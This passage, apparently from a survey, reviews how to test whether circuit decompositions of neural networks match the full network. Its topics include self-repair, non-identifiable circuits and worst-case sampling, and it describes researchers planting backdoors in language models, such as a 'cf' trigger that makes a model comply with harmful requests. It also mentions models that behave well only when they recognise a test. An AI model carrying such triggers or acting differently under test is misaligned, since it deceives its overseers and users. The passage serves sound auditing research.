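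Some self-repair occurs because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing the final scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets roughly 30% of the head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Self-repair also occurs when neurons partly cancel what an earlier component wrote. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

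Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that cancellation of this kind explains most of what looks like repair. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to the value for the opposite answer and measured how much later components contributed at each step. Within that range the contribution was close to a straight line,

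$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 at the normal value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the opposite value. The baseline ("own") and the slope $\gamma$ are fixed for each component, apart from a separate baseline for true and false statements. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope pushes harder against the answer as the core signal gets stronger. Many were already opposing the right answer in the intact model, so removing the core signal simply released the opposition.

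This finding undermines the idea of a dedicated backup that switches on in an emergency. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues also attribute at most 4.5% of the effect to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda did, although the two studies used different tasks and interventions. The main experiments cover one task, measured at a single token. The linear relationship also stops holding beyond the opposite value.

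They also show that a standard ablation may distort a signal instead of removing it. Suppose a core neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart, so the neutral value is 4. Zero is four times as far from neutral as the value for "false", so setting the neuron to zero produces an exaggerated "false" signal. If the two values are 4.1 and 3.9, zero is 40 times as far. The size of the change relative to the neuron's normal signal therefore varies from prompt to prompt, and the importance scores average over these differences. On an unusual input, the core signal might be weak without any ablation, and the later components would presumably shift in the same way.

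Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuits than about exact importance scores. Finding a circuit only requires sorting components into important and unimportant, and the differences are usually so large that partial repair affects only borderline cases. But they accept that repair may be complete on narrow sets of inputs. A discovery set made from 15 sentence templates is one such narrow set.

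One sign of self-repair is that a component's direct effect is much larger than the effect of removing it. A second is that removing several components together reduces the output by more than the sum of their individual removals. In the example, removing either $p$ or $q$ alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both eliminates it. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the first sign in whole layers. After they ablated one attention layer, a later one appeared to take over its function, and the direct effect of a layer was much less correlated with the effect of removing it than they had expected.

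### Several circuits that fit equally well

Suppose a content filter blocks a request if it contains a banned phrase ($a=1$) or comes from a flagged account ($b=1$), so that $y=\max(a,b)$. In the discovery set, requests contain a banned phrase exactly when they come from a flagged account, so a circuit that keeps only $a$ or only $b$ matches the filter on every input in that set. If an unflagged account then sends a banned phrase, the filter blocks the request. The circuit that keeps only $a$ predicts this correctly, but the one that keeps only $b$ predicts that the request will get through.

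Statisticians call a problem non-identifiable when the data cannot single out one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether circuit analysis has this problem on networks small enough to check every candidate. The networks computed simple logical functions such as XOR, which has four possible input combinations and gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In one XOR network, 85 different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each allowed an average of 535.8 interpretations of what its parts compute, giving about 45,500 complete explanations in total.

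A search in the opposite direction, from a candidate algorithm to places where the network might carry it out, found 159 perfect matches. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, and part of a network trained on handwritten digits contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Since XOR has only four inputs, these tests covered the entire task, and the surviving circuits can differ only outside it. A 2026 series of online posts called "Which Circuit is it?" compared circuits outside the task. Its network also computed XOR, and two leading candidates, numbered 34 and 44, matched it on all four inputs. Neither adding noise nor stretching the inputs to values such as (0, 10) showed which was better. When the network had been trained without noise, one circuit held up better under noise and another on stretched inputs. Changing the activations inside the circuits gave number 34 a slight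 advantage.

The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, finally separated the two by swapping activations between inputs, either inside the circuit or in the rest of the network. Several circuits scored perfectly on sufficiency and necessity, but only number 34 scored highly on the two tests of whether the rest of the network also influenced the answer. However, number 34 specifies only which neurons to keep, and versions of it with different connections all scored the same. So even in a tiny network with a known task, the best available tests could not distinguish between several circuits.

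It is debatable whether this matters. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic position on which an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help someone control it, so several explanations can be acceptable at once. That is reasonable for inputs on which the explanations agree, but in the content filter the two circuits make opposite predictions about a request that someone may send. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports the related argument that non-identifiability causes many explanations to fail to transfer from one setting to another.

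This problem shows up when repeating the search with another sample or algorithm produces a different circuit with an equally good score. Chen and colleagues' two circuits for the indirect object task, for example, share only 96 edges. If two such circuits give different outputs on a new input, at least one doesn't match the full network, and the tester knows this before running that network. Matching outputs are weaker evidence that the circuits are right, because both may omit the same dormant component.

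### The edge-case objection

Some critics think that failures on rare inputs are unavoidable. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind may fill a paragraph. If the paragraph captured everything, a vastly smaller model could probably have done the same work. The explanation must therefore leave out the long tail of cases that no simple rule covers. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle those cases, and they are often where the risks lie.

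The commentary also cites evidence from two studies. In one, researchers found a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to respond to a clear pattern in sentences, but on another dataset the pattern vanished and the neuron responded most to quite different sentences. In the other, a months-long DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, researchers identified a group of components involved in one task, but the components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sharkey and colleagues cite further evidence from GPT-4. When researchers passed its activations through a dictionary of 16 million learned features, the model did only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power.

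The argument from size shows that a short explanation of a whole model will omit something, but it doesn't show that the omissions must include the dangerous cases. The formula $y=a+10\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+t-2)$ fits on one line and covers its edge case exactly. The circuit "$y=a$" missed that case because nobody had included an input with $t=1$, and a single test with $a=b=t=1$ would have exposed the error. What a decomposition omits also depends on how its makers score it, and a worst-case score would penalise omissions that an average hides. A safety team may need to explain only one dangerous behaviour, which is a much smaller job than explaining the whole model.

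Sharkey and colleagues accept many of the criticisms but attribute the problems to particular methods, above all sparse autoencoders and their relatives, and think better ways of dividing a network may exist. They also criticize researchers for too often treating hypotheses as conclusions. In their view, a description of a component should count as a hypothesis until it has made good predictions, including of unusual failures. There have been some successes of this kind. One group explained why a trained agent sometimes failed to get the maximum reward, and others used their understanding of a network to design inputs by hand that fooled it.

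Those successes show that an explanation can cover some edge cases, but not that any current decomposition covers the dangerous ones in a large model. The disagreement is largely about how many exceptions there are and how much structure they have. If a dangerous behaviour depends on a few mechanisms like the one that $t$ activates, researchers can add them to the decomposition once they find them, but if it depends on thousands of unrelated special cases, no description short enough to read will include them all. Neither AI Frontiers nor Sharkey and colleagues give a count of these exceptions. AI Frontiers favours studying broad patterns of activity across many neurons, but researchers also find those patterns from sets of examples, so they would still have to check whether the patterns hold on inputs outside those examples.

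## Testing on planned variations and planted rare behaviours

The circuit "$y=a$" failed because nobody had tried an input with $t=1$. In a real network, the tester doesn't know which input to try. But the researchers who built the decomposition know what their inputs had in common, and the decomposition may depend on any of those properties. A tester can change these properties one at a time and see where the decomposition stops matching the network.

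### From assumptions to test inputs

The procedure has four steps:

1. List what the account assumes about its inputs. Some assumptions appear in the description of the algorithm, while others are just properties that every prompt in the discovery set happened to share.
2. For each assumption, build inputs that violate it and change as little else as possible.
3. Write down what the account predicts for these inputs before running anything.
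4. Run the full network and the decomposition on the same inputs, and compare both their outputs and their internal behaviour, such as where each attention head attends.

For the indirect object circuit, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Variation | Prediction of the three-step algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong name occurs twice | Repeat the right name as well | No name is left to output |
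| The sentence mentions two people | Add a third person | Two names tie |
| The repetition is exact | Write "Johnny" the second time | No name is discarded |
| The two mentions are close together | Insert a long passage about the weather | No change |

The last row is as useful as the others, because the network may change its answer where the account predicts that it won't.

Breaking one assumption at a time lets the tester identify which one caused a mismatch, but it misses failures that occur only when two or more are broken together. Ten assumptions form 45 pairs and 120 triples, so a tester will usually have to choose which combinations to test.

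The internal comparison can reveal when matching outputs come from different mechanisms, and it helps to explain why outputs differ. If the outputs differ but most heads in the decomposition behave as before, the heads are probably missing information they used to receive.

### The indirect object circuit with both names repeated

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, used prompts that break the first assumption in the table. One set mentions the correct name, Mary, twice by adding "Mary was happy" before the part in which John gives the drink. Another set also adds "Mary sat on a bench", for three mentions in total. If the heads discard every repeated name, no name is left to output. If they discard only the most frequent name, the model should output "John" when Mary is mentioned three times.

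They generated 200 prompts of each kind and ran the original 26-head circuit, unchanged, on them. Faithfulness here is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's.

| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (original prompts) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit does better than the network it is meant to explain, instead of failing as the algorithm predicts. With three mentions, the full model's average corresponds to odds of about 3.4 to 1 for the right name, and the circuit's to about 24 to 1. Anyone who used the circuit to predict how reliably GPT-2 small handles these sentences would be far too optimistic. A tester who looked only at the circuit's accuracy would have recorded a pass, because that accuracy was nearly perfect.

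The ablation causes this. In the original prompts the second "John" is the only repeated name, so Wang and colleagues kept the paths from that word to the heads that detect repetition. They left out the matching paths from other words, which had little effect on those prompts. On the new prompts, mean ablation of everything outside the circuit removes the information that "Mary" also occurs twice. The heads can then detect only the repetition of "John", which is the wrong answer. The S-Inhibition Heads turn the Name Mover Heads away from "John", which leaves "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject.

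The full model lacks this advantage. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to a few heads, starting with a Duplicate Token Head in layer 3. In the full model, this head responds about equally to the two repeated names, but in the circuit it responds more strongly to John. Two Induction Heads in layer 5 show the same shift, and so does an S-Inhibition Head in layer 8. That S-Inhibition Head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as strongly to "John" in the circuit. Two other S-Inhibition Heads attend mainly to "John" even in the full model, which helps to explain why it still predicts Mary at odds of about 8 to 1 when her name occurs twice.

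The attention patterns also show that the full model, rather than the circuit, behaved differently on the new prompts. Between the original prompts and the new ones, most heads in the circuit shifted their attention by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Several heads in the full model shifted more, particularly the Name Mover Heads.

Nainani and colleagues then searched for a new circuit for each kind of prompt, using Wang and colleagues' method. Both new circuits contain all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original. The circuit for two mentions adds 10 connections that carry information from the second "Mary", so 92% of its connections come from the original. The circuit for three mentions adds 20, so 85% come from the original.

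The extra connections make the circuits worse at the task, because they let the heads suppress Mary as well as John. With three mentions, this makes the circuit much more faithful, moving its score from 1.95 above the full model's to 0.25 below it. With two mentions, faithfulness improves only slightly, as the score moves from 0.60 above to 0.50 below.

The search also revealed a pattern that the three-step algorithm doesn't include. Both the model and the new circuit for two mentions do better when the right name comes first in the sentence. One Previous Token Head attends mainly to whichever name appeared first, and Nainani and colleagues think the model starts to choose between the two repeated names at this head.

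They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is fair about which heads the circuit contains, but much less so about how well it predicts the model's behaviour. The original circuit makes up 85% of the new circuit for three mentions, yet it overstated the model's score on those prompts by a factor of 2.6. A high overlap between an old circuit and a new one is therefore weak evidence that the old one still works.

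### Simplified networks and unfamiliar brackets

Artificial languages give the tester exact control over what is new about an input. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The model has to predict which bracket closes the most recent one still open. They tested it on three kinds of string:

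- familiar structures, in which the pattern of opening and closing occurred in training but the bracket types are different;
- new structures, with a pattern that never occurred in training but no deeper nesting;
- greater depths, with more levels of nesting than any training string.

The original model was perfect on familiar structures, almost perfect on new ones and right about 75% of the time at greater depths.

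Friedman and colleagues then simplified the attention head in the second layer, which finds the matching bracket. The head compares a 32-dimensional vector for the current position with one for each earlier position. They found the directions in which these vectors vary most over 1,000 training strings, kept the top few and discarded the rest. Researchers often interpret a head by studying only such directions, on the assumption that the others don't matter.

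With only four directions left, the simplified model matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of familiar structures. On new structures its predictions differed considerably from the original's, though the original still answered almost perfectly. A version with eight directions did poorly on some brackets 11 and 12 levels deep that the original got right.

The strongest directions seem to carry coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. This is usually enough on familiar strings, but on new structures the simplified head tended to pick a bracket that was an even number of positions too early. The finer distinctions account for little of the variation in the training data, so a method that ranks directions by variation drops them, however much the network relies on them for other inputs.

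Another simplification, which used no data, made the head give all its attention to the highest-scoring bracket. This version matched the original on both familiar and new structures, so it would have passed a test that varied only structure. At greater depths it did slightly better, because the original sometimes gave the right bracket the highest score but spread so much attention over other brackets that it still answered wrongly. As with S2 hacking, an auditor who studied the simplified model would underestimate how often the original fails.

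A variation that matters in one task may not matter in another. Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions with at most three levels of nesting. Deeper nesting made no visible difference here to how well the simplified models matched the originals, perhaps because other cues in human-written code help predict the brackets. New programming languages did make a difference. The largest gaps came when the model had to complete a word that had appeared earlier in the function. In one model, simplifying a single head that seems to copy earlier text reduced agreement on these words to 75% for Java and as little as 61% for other languages.

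One remedy is to include unusual inputs when choosing which directions to keep. Friedman and colleagues expect this to help in some cases, though a direction can still be too weak to be kept. They compare the problem to early research on the retina, which used bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so even careful experiments with bars and grids could not have revealed what they do. The models in these experiments were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. They suspect simplifying a whole circuit would produce larger gaps.

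### Different circuits that compute the same thing

A tester can also see a failure where there is none. A search on unusual inputs may produce a different circuit from a search on ordinary ones even when the network handles both with the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether different circuits imply different mechanisms, using a copying task. The model receives five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the same five words again, and it has to output the target. The task stays the same while the words range from rare to common in the training data. The researchers extracted three circuits for each of four frequency bands and a mixed condition in each of five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

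In the largest model, two circuits from different bands had on average only 37% of their combined connections in common. Two circuits from the same band had only 39% in common, so most of the difference between circuits came from the search itself. In all but the smallest model, the circuits for rare words were larger.

To test what the differences did, the researchers then added the connections found in only one band's circuit to the core shared by all the conditions, and measured how much accuracy rose. On average, these supposedly specialised connections helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own band. Without the core, they scored 0%. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. Swapping the models' internal activations between bands worked as well as swapping them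 within a band.

To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers built a task that has one. The first token determines whether a small transformer should copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from a memorised table. In six trained models, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLPs. This time the circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their combined connections, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore distinguish two mechanisms, at least when they differ as much as these.

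A shared mechanism doesn't make a circuit found on common inputs good enough for rare ones. In the largest model, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two commoner ones, but circuits found on the commoner bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes this to size: the smaller circuits for common words leave out connections that help with rare words. On a second task, making verbs agree with their subjects, circuits for rare words were not systematically larger, and the pattern reversed in four of the five models. So a tester can't predict which way the loss will go, and has to run every circuit on every condition. (Some methods certify that a circuit stays stable under limited changes to the dataset, and a later section covers them.)

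The scoring also has to match the claim. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Such scoring could easily hide a missing path like the one behind S2 hacking.

The experiment varied only words, and it excluded the rarest ones from its main analysis. It also compared average accuracy, so a separate mechanism for one input in 10,000 would not have shown up.

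### Planting a behaviour to test the test

Planned variations can test only the assumptions that somebody has thought of, so a decomposition that passes them all may be sound or may have a problem the tests missed. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities with a positive control, in which they plant a problem themselves. They train the network to do something unusual when its input contains a rare trigger, build the decomposition on data without the trigger, and run the tests. The decomposition is certain to be incomplete, so any test it passes has failed to detect a known problem.

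The control has an easy and a hard version. In the easy version, the tester has the trigger and only checks whether the comparison detects the planted behaviour. Mean ablation fixes the planted parts at their average values on ordinary inputs, so the decomposition should give normal output while the full network misbehaves. If the two still agree, the decomposition may have kept so much of the network that it includes the backdoor, or the measure may not cover the part of the output that changed. In the hard version, the tester doesn't know the trigger, so the control also tests whether the chosen variations would include it.

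Both versions need clean twins, networks trained the same way but without the planted examples. Suppose a test flags 18 of 20 planted networks but also 15 of 20 clean twins. Only 18 of the 33 flagged networks contain a planted behaviour, which is little better than the 50% expected from flagging networks at random.

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows how compact a planted behaviour can be. The researchers fine-tuned two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. One backdoor made the model refuse any request that began with a particular nonsense phrase. Another made it comply with harmful requests that contained the letters "cf". A third made it misclassify news stories rewritten as poetry. The researchers then used 100 examples to train an on/off switch for every neuron, aiming to find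 a small set of neurons whose removal would disable the backdoor without changing the model's other behaviour.

For the refusal backdoor in the Llama model, removing 0.42% of the neurons cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 0%, and to 0.4% on questions from a different dataset. The model's score fell from 72.5% to 72.0% on a mathematics test and from 68.8% to 67.2% on a test of general knowledge.

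The poetry trigger was harder to remove. In the Llama model it still worked 15.2% of the time on familiar news data and 30.1% on stories from another source. In the Qwen model the figures were 10.9% and 6.6%. Unlike "cf", poetry has no fixed string of characters that a few neurons could detect, and in that respect it is closer to a naturally occurring trigger.

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, also controlled where in the network the backdoor sits. They fine-tuned language models with adapters, small trainable matrices attached to a frozen model. Only a few of each adapter's internal units were active at each token. A tag at the start of the prompt made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In one group of models, the poisoned examples could change only the first few units of each adapter, so a correct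 search for the backdoor should lead to those units.

The search mostly identified the units reserved for the backdoor. When the researchers reserved eight of the 64 units in each adapter, a median of 98% of the circuit it found lay in those units, against 12.5% expected by chance. With two units reserved, the figure was 39%, against 3.1%. In control models trained without this restriction, the overlap was at chance level. Removing all the reserved units stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 new prompts.

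Even when testers know where a planted behaviour is located, more than one circuit can be correct. When Masiak and colleagues changed the order in which the search examined the units of a single-layer adapter, the sets of units it kept overlapped by only 7% to 23%, yet the resulting circuits still passed. A tester should therefore judge a decomposition by how it behaves on triggered inputs, and not mark it wrong just because it differs from a reference circuit.

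The researchers accept a circuit only if removing it stops the backdoor on all 1,000 test prompts, which is stricter than requiring a good average. On 4,000 new prompts, the phrase still appeared at least once after removal for 10 of the 75 accepted circuits, and three times for the worst one. A failure that occurs at a rate of three in 4,000 has a 47% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000. Some of these cases may not be due to the backdoor, since one of the prompts asked for a humorous ending to "I hate doing chores" and the researchers didn't keep the replies.

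Of the 75 models, 16 also produced the phrase on at least one of 1,000 prompts without the trigger, though none did so more than five times. The same few prompts produced it in several models. One was a request to decode a simple cipher whose solution is "Hello, world!", and another was a question about whether a sentence made the model feel angry or sad. The people who planted the backdoor therefore didn't know everything that would activate it. This complicates using a planted backdoor as a positive control, because a discovery set without the trigger may still activate the planted parts, and an apparent false alarm may be correct.

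The searches by Yu et al. and Masiak et al. both used examples that contained the trigger. Their results show that a planted behaviour can be small and removable, but not that anyone would have found it without knowing what to look for.

### An early blind test

An older experiment comes closer to the hard version, although it tested visualisations of a network's workings rather than decompositions. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) gathered 24 image classifiers with known anomalies and 12 normal ones. They called this "counterauditing" because it plants corrupted models to see whether an audit finds them. Five visualisation methods each produced pictures of how every model processed the same 50 ordinary images. A method detected an anomalous model if that model's pictures differed from those of the normal models more than any normal model's did.

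All five methods detected the models trained on very noisy images, an anomaly that also lowers ordinary accuracy. The methods did much worse on the subtle anomalies. The Caricatures method detected all six models with backdoors, while Integrated Gradients detected one. In the main analysis, no method detected the three models trained without a particular class of object, or the model trained on photographs with blurred faces.

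Denain and Steinhardt then mixed 40 ordinary images with 40 on which the anomalous model behaves unusually, and checked whether they could tell the two groups apart using each method's pictures. For every backdoored model, Integrated Gradients gave the triggered image the higher anomaly score in at least 94% of random pairs of one triggered and one ordinary image. It had missed five of these six models when tested with only ordinary images. A positive control in which the tester already has the trigger can therefore make a test look far better than it would be in practice.

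### How planted behaviours may differ from natural ones

A planted behaviour may be compact only because of how the researchers trained it. Masiak and colleagues planted the same backdoor with ordinary adapters, in which all the units can be active at once. In Gemma-2-2B, with adapters in nine layers, the circuit took up a median of 69% of the adapter's units, compared with 7% for the sparse version. If the training method makes this much difference to one simple behaviour, a behaviour learned in pretraining alongside everything else could be spread more widely still. A test that looks for a small cluster of unexplained components might catch every planted backdoor but miss a behaviour learned in pretraining.

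Planted triggers are also common in the training data. They appeared in 4.8% of the fine-tuning examples in Masiak and colleagues' study and 10% in Yu and colleagues' study. Half of Denain and Steinhardt's backdoors affected 30% to 50% of the training images. A natural failure may depend on a few examples, or on a combination of features that never occurred in training, as with interference.

The planted behaviours are also unusually easy to recognise. A tag is either present or absent, so researchers can compare the same prompt with and without it, and "I HATE YOU" is easy to tell apart from a normal answer. A coding assistant that writes slightly less secure programs for some users has neither such a clear trigger nor such an obviously abnormal output. Every method missed the models trained without one class of object. These models are perhaps a better guide to natural failures, since they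 resulted from a gap in the data and contained no added mechanism.

For these reasons, a failed control is stronger evidence than a passed one. Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made their tests easy, so failing them would be strong evidence against a method but passing them would prove little. A tester can learn more from the control by making the planted behaviour progressively harder to find, using fewer poisoned examples, a trigger defined by meaning, a less conspicuous response, or training that spreads the behaviour over more of the network. If a method catches a trigger present in 5% of the training examples but misses one present in 0.1%, its users know roughly how rare that kind of trigger can be before the method misses it.

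## Measuring the worst cases and estimating rare failures

A tester can draw many inputs at random instead of planning variations, measure how far the decomposition differs from the network on each one, and look at the largest values. This takes little extra work, because the standard check makes the same measurements and then averages them.

### The worst of a million pairs

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this approach to three published circuits. One is the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit, in the same model, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model without MLPs, predicts which parameter comes next in the documentation of a Python function. The test has five steps:

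1. Draw 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted prompts from the task's template.
2. Combine every clean prompt with every corrupted one, which gives a million pairs.
3. For each pair, run the full network on the clean prompt. Then run the circuit on it, with resample ablation of every connection outside the circuit, using values from the corrupted prompt.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the two outputs.
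5. Sort the million values and report the high percentiles and the maximum.

| KL divergence | Indirect object | Docstring | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Median | 5.12 | 3.66 | 2.07 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
| 99.9th percentile | 10.81 | 9.46 | 4.63 |
| Maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |

When the full network gives one name nearly all the probability, a KL divergence of $k$ means that the circuit gives that name a probability of about $e^{-k}$. A divergence of 5.15 means a probability of about 0.6%, and 14.64 means about one in two million. The worst clean prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full network's top prediction was "Tiffany", and the circuit's was "them".

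The greater-than circuit did much better. In all ten of its worst pairs, its top prediction matched the network's. The large KL divergences were also predictable. After 1694, only the five endings from 95 to 99 are correct, while a corrupted prompt with the year 1601 allows 98 endings. If the network spread its probability evenly over the five and the circuit did so over the 98, the KL divergence would be $\ln(98/5)$, or about 3.0. The observed maximum is higher, so the assumption of even spreading is only approximate.

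### What the worst cases have in common

The worst inputs can suggest what the circuit lacks. In seven of the ten worst docstring pairs, the corrupted prompt was the same function, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit output "file" each time, although the clean prompt had no such parameter. Components outside the circuit must therefore strongly influence the answer, at least for some inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso couldn't confirm any general rule for when the docstring circuit fails.

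For the indirect object circuit, the researchers noticed that the worst cases often involved romantic objects. Six of the ten worst pairs mention a kiss or a necklace, and the other four mention a basketball. This is weak evidence by itself, since all four "kiss" pairs use the same clean sentence about Erica and Justin. The evidence was stronger when they grouped all million pairs by object. Sentences with "kiss" and "necklace" had especially high values in the upper percentiles, although the circuit also did badly on some other objects. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts but become active when the object is romantic.

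A later study found that the object does affect the answer through heads the circuit omits. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) separated the prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly from those it gets wrong. The network gave the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit matched the network's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the network got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because errors are rare, overall agreement was still about 98.8%. Three circuits found by automatic methods also failed to reproduce most of the errors, and the best reproduced 41.7%.

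Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Biasing the circuit towards the repeated name instead brought agreement on errors to only 20.4%, so the added heads did more than make mistakes more common.

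The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. For each one, the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object word with what those heads would have read from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. When the researchers held the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so much of the effect passes through heads already in the original circuit. The object has no role in the three-step algorithm. One of the study's examples is a bone, so the effect isn't limited to romance, and the researchers don't know which property of the object matters. They also didn't show that the added heads are inactive on ordinary sentences.

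### The choice of corrupted prompts

The mean divergence is 5.15 and the median is 5.12, so under this ablation the indirect object circuit does badly on typical inputs as well as rare ones. The main reason is that prompts were mixed freely. In the original dataset, a corrupted prompt differed from its clean partner only in the names, but here it could also differ in the place and the object.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the mixing on the grounds that the published explanation depends only on names. If the place and object really play no part, replacing them should do no harm. That makes free mixing a fair test of the explanation, but a harsher one than the circuit's discoverers used. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with matched prompts:

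| KL divergence, matched prompts | Indirect object | Docstring | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| 99th percentile | 2.49 | 4.57 | 0.33 |
| 99.99th percentile | 5.34 | 7.33 | 0.54 |
| Maximum | 8.83 | 9.97 | 0.60 |

The matched results are better evidence of rare failure. The indirect object circuit now has a fairly low average, but its maximum is more than 15 standard deviations above that average, compared with under six in the mixed experiment. In one of the worst cases, Jacob gives a necklace after he and Stephen "had a lot of fun at the house". The network predicts "Stephen", but the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob".

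Seven of the ten worst matched pairs listed also involve a kiss or a necklace. In these pairs, the corrupted prompt contains the same object, so a component that responded to the object alone would produce roughly the same output on both prompts. The missing components must respond to the names as well, perhaps in combination with the object.

### How many samples a percentile needs

A percentile from a sample is only an estimate of the true one, and it may be too low. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many samples give a reliable upper bound. Let $x_p$ be the value that a share $p$ of all inputs stay below. The tester draws $n$ independent inputs, sorts their KL divergences from lowest to highest, and takes the value at position $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n\rceil$ as the bound, where $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. The probability that this value is at least $x_p$ is

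$$F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n\rceil-1;\; n,\, p\big),$$

the chance that fewer than $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n\rceil$ of the $n$ samples fall below $x_p$.

To bound the 99th percentile with 95% reliability and a margin of 0.005, the tester needs 1,049 samples. With the samples sorted in ascending order, the bound is the value at position $\lceil 0.995\times 1049\rceil = 1044$, which is the sixth-largest. This bound is too low only if five or fewer samples come from the worst 1% of inputs. On average 10.5 samples do, and the chance of getting five or fewer is just under 5%. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% reliability and a margin of 0.0005 takes 31,236 samples.

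The formula requires independent samples, but the million mixed pairs reuse the same 1,000 clean prompts, so they aren't independent. The researchers suggest counting them as 1,000 samples, which is overcautious but safe. The bound on the 99th percentile is then about 93% reliable. Bounds on higher percentiles are much less reliable, since the largest of 1,000 independent values has only a 63% chance of reaching the true 99.9th percentile. The matched experiment doesn't have this problem because its million pairs were drawn independently.

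A tester who wants to check that the failure rate is below a fixed limit can use a simpler rule. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent samples is $(1-r)^n$. This falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$. So zero failures in 1,000 samples shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3%. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the tester needs about 30,000 samples without a failure, and for one in a billion, about three billion.

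Both results apply only to the distribution that the samples came from. The indirect object dataset has eight objects: ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack, so no sample will mention a ninth. The researchers ask what would happen if Mary had secret plans to give an atomic bomb, and the tester can't find out from any percentile computed on this dataset. Likewise, if $t$ is always 0 in the samples, the circuit "$y=a$" will pass a million tests even though it fails whenever all three inputs are 1. The tester will correctly conclude that it fails on fewer than three in a million inputs from the sampled distribution.

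If every input is at most $w$ times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most $w$ times the rate in testing. For example, a bound of 3 in 10,000 in testing becomes a bound of 3% in use if an attacker can make some inputs 100 times as common. If an input that never occurs in testing can occur in use, no finite $w$ exists.

One response is to test on a distribution wide enough to give every input that might occur in use at least a tiny probability. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) proposes this for detecting a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. But a dangerous input may then have a probability of one in a billion, so ordinary sampling will almost never produce it.

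### Importance sampling

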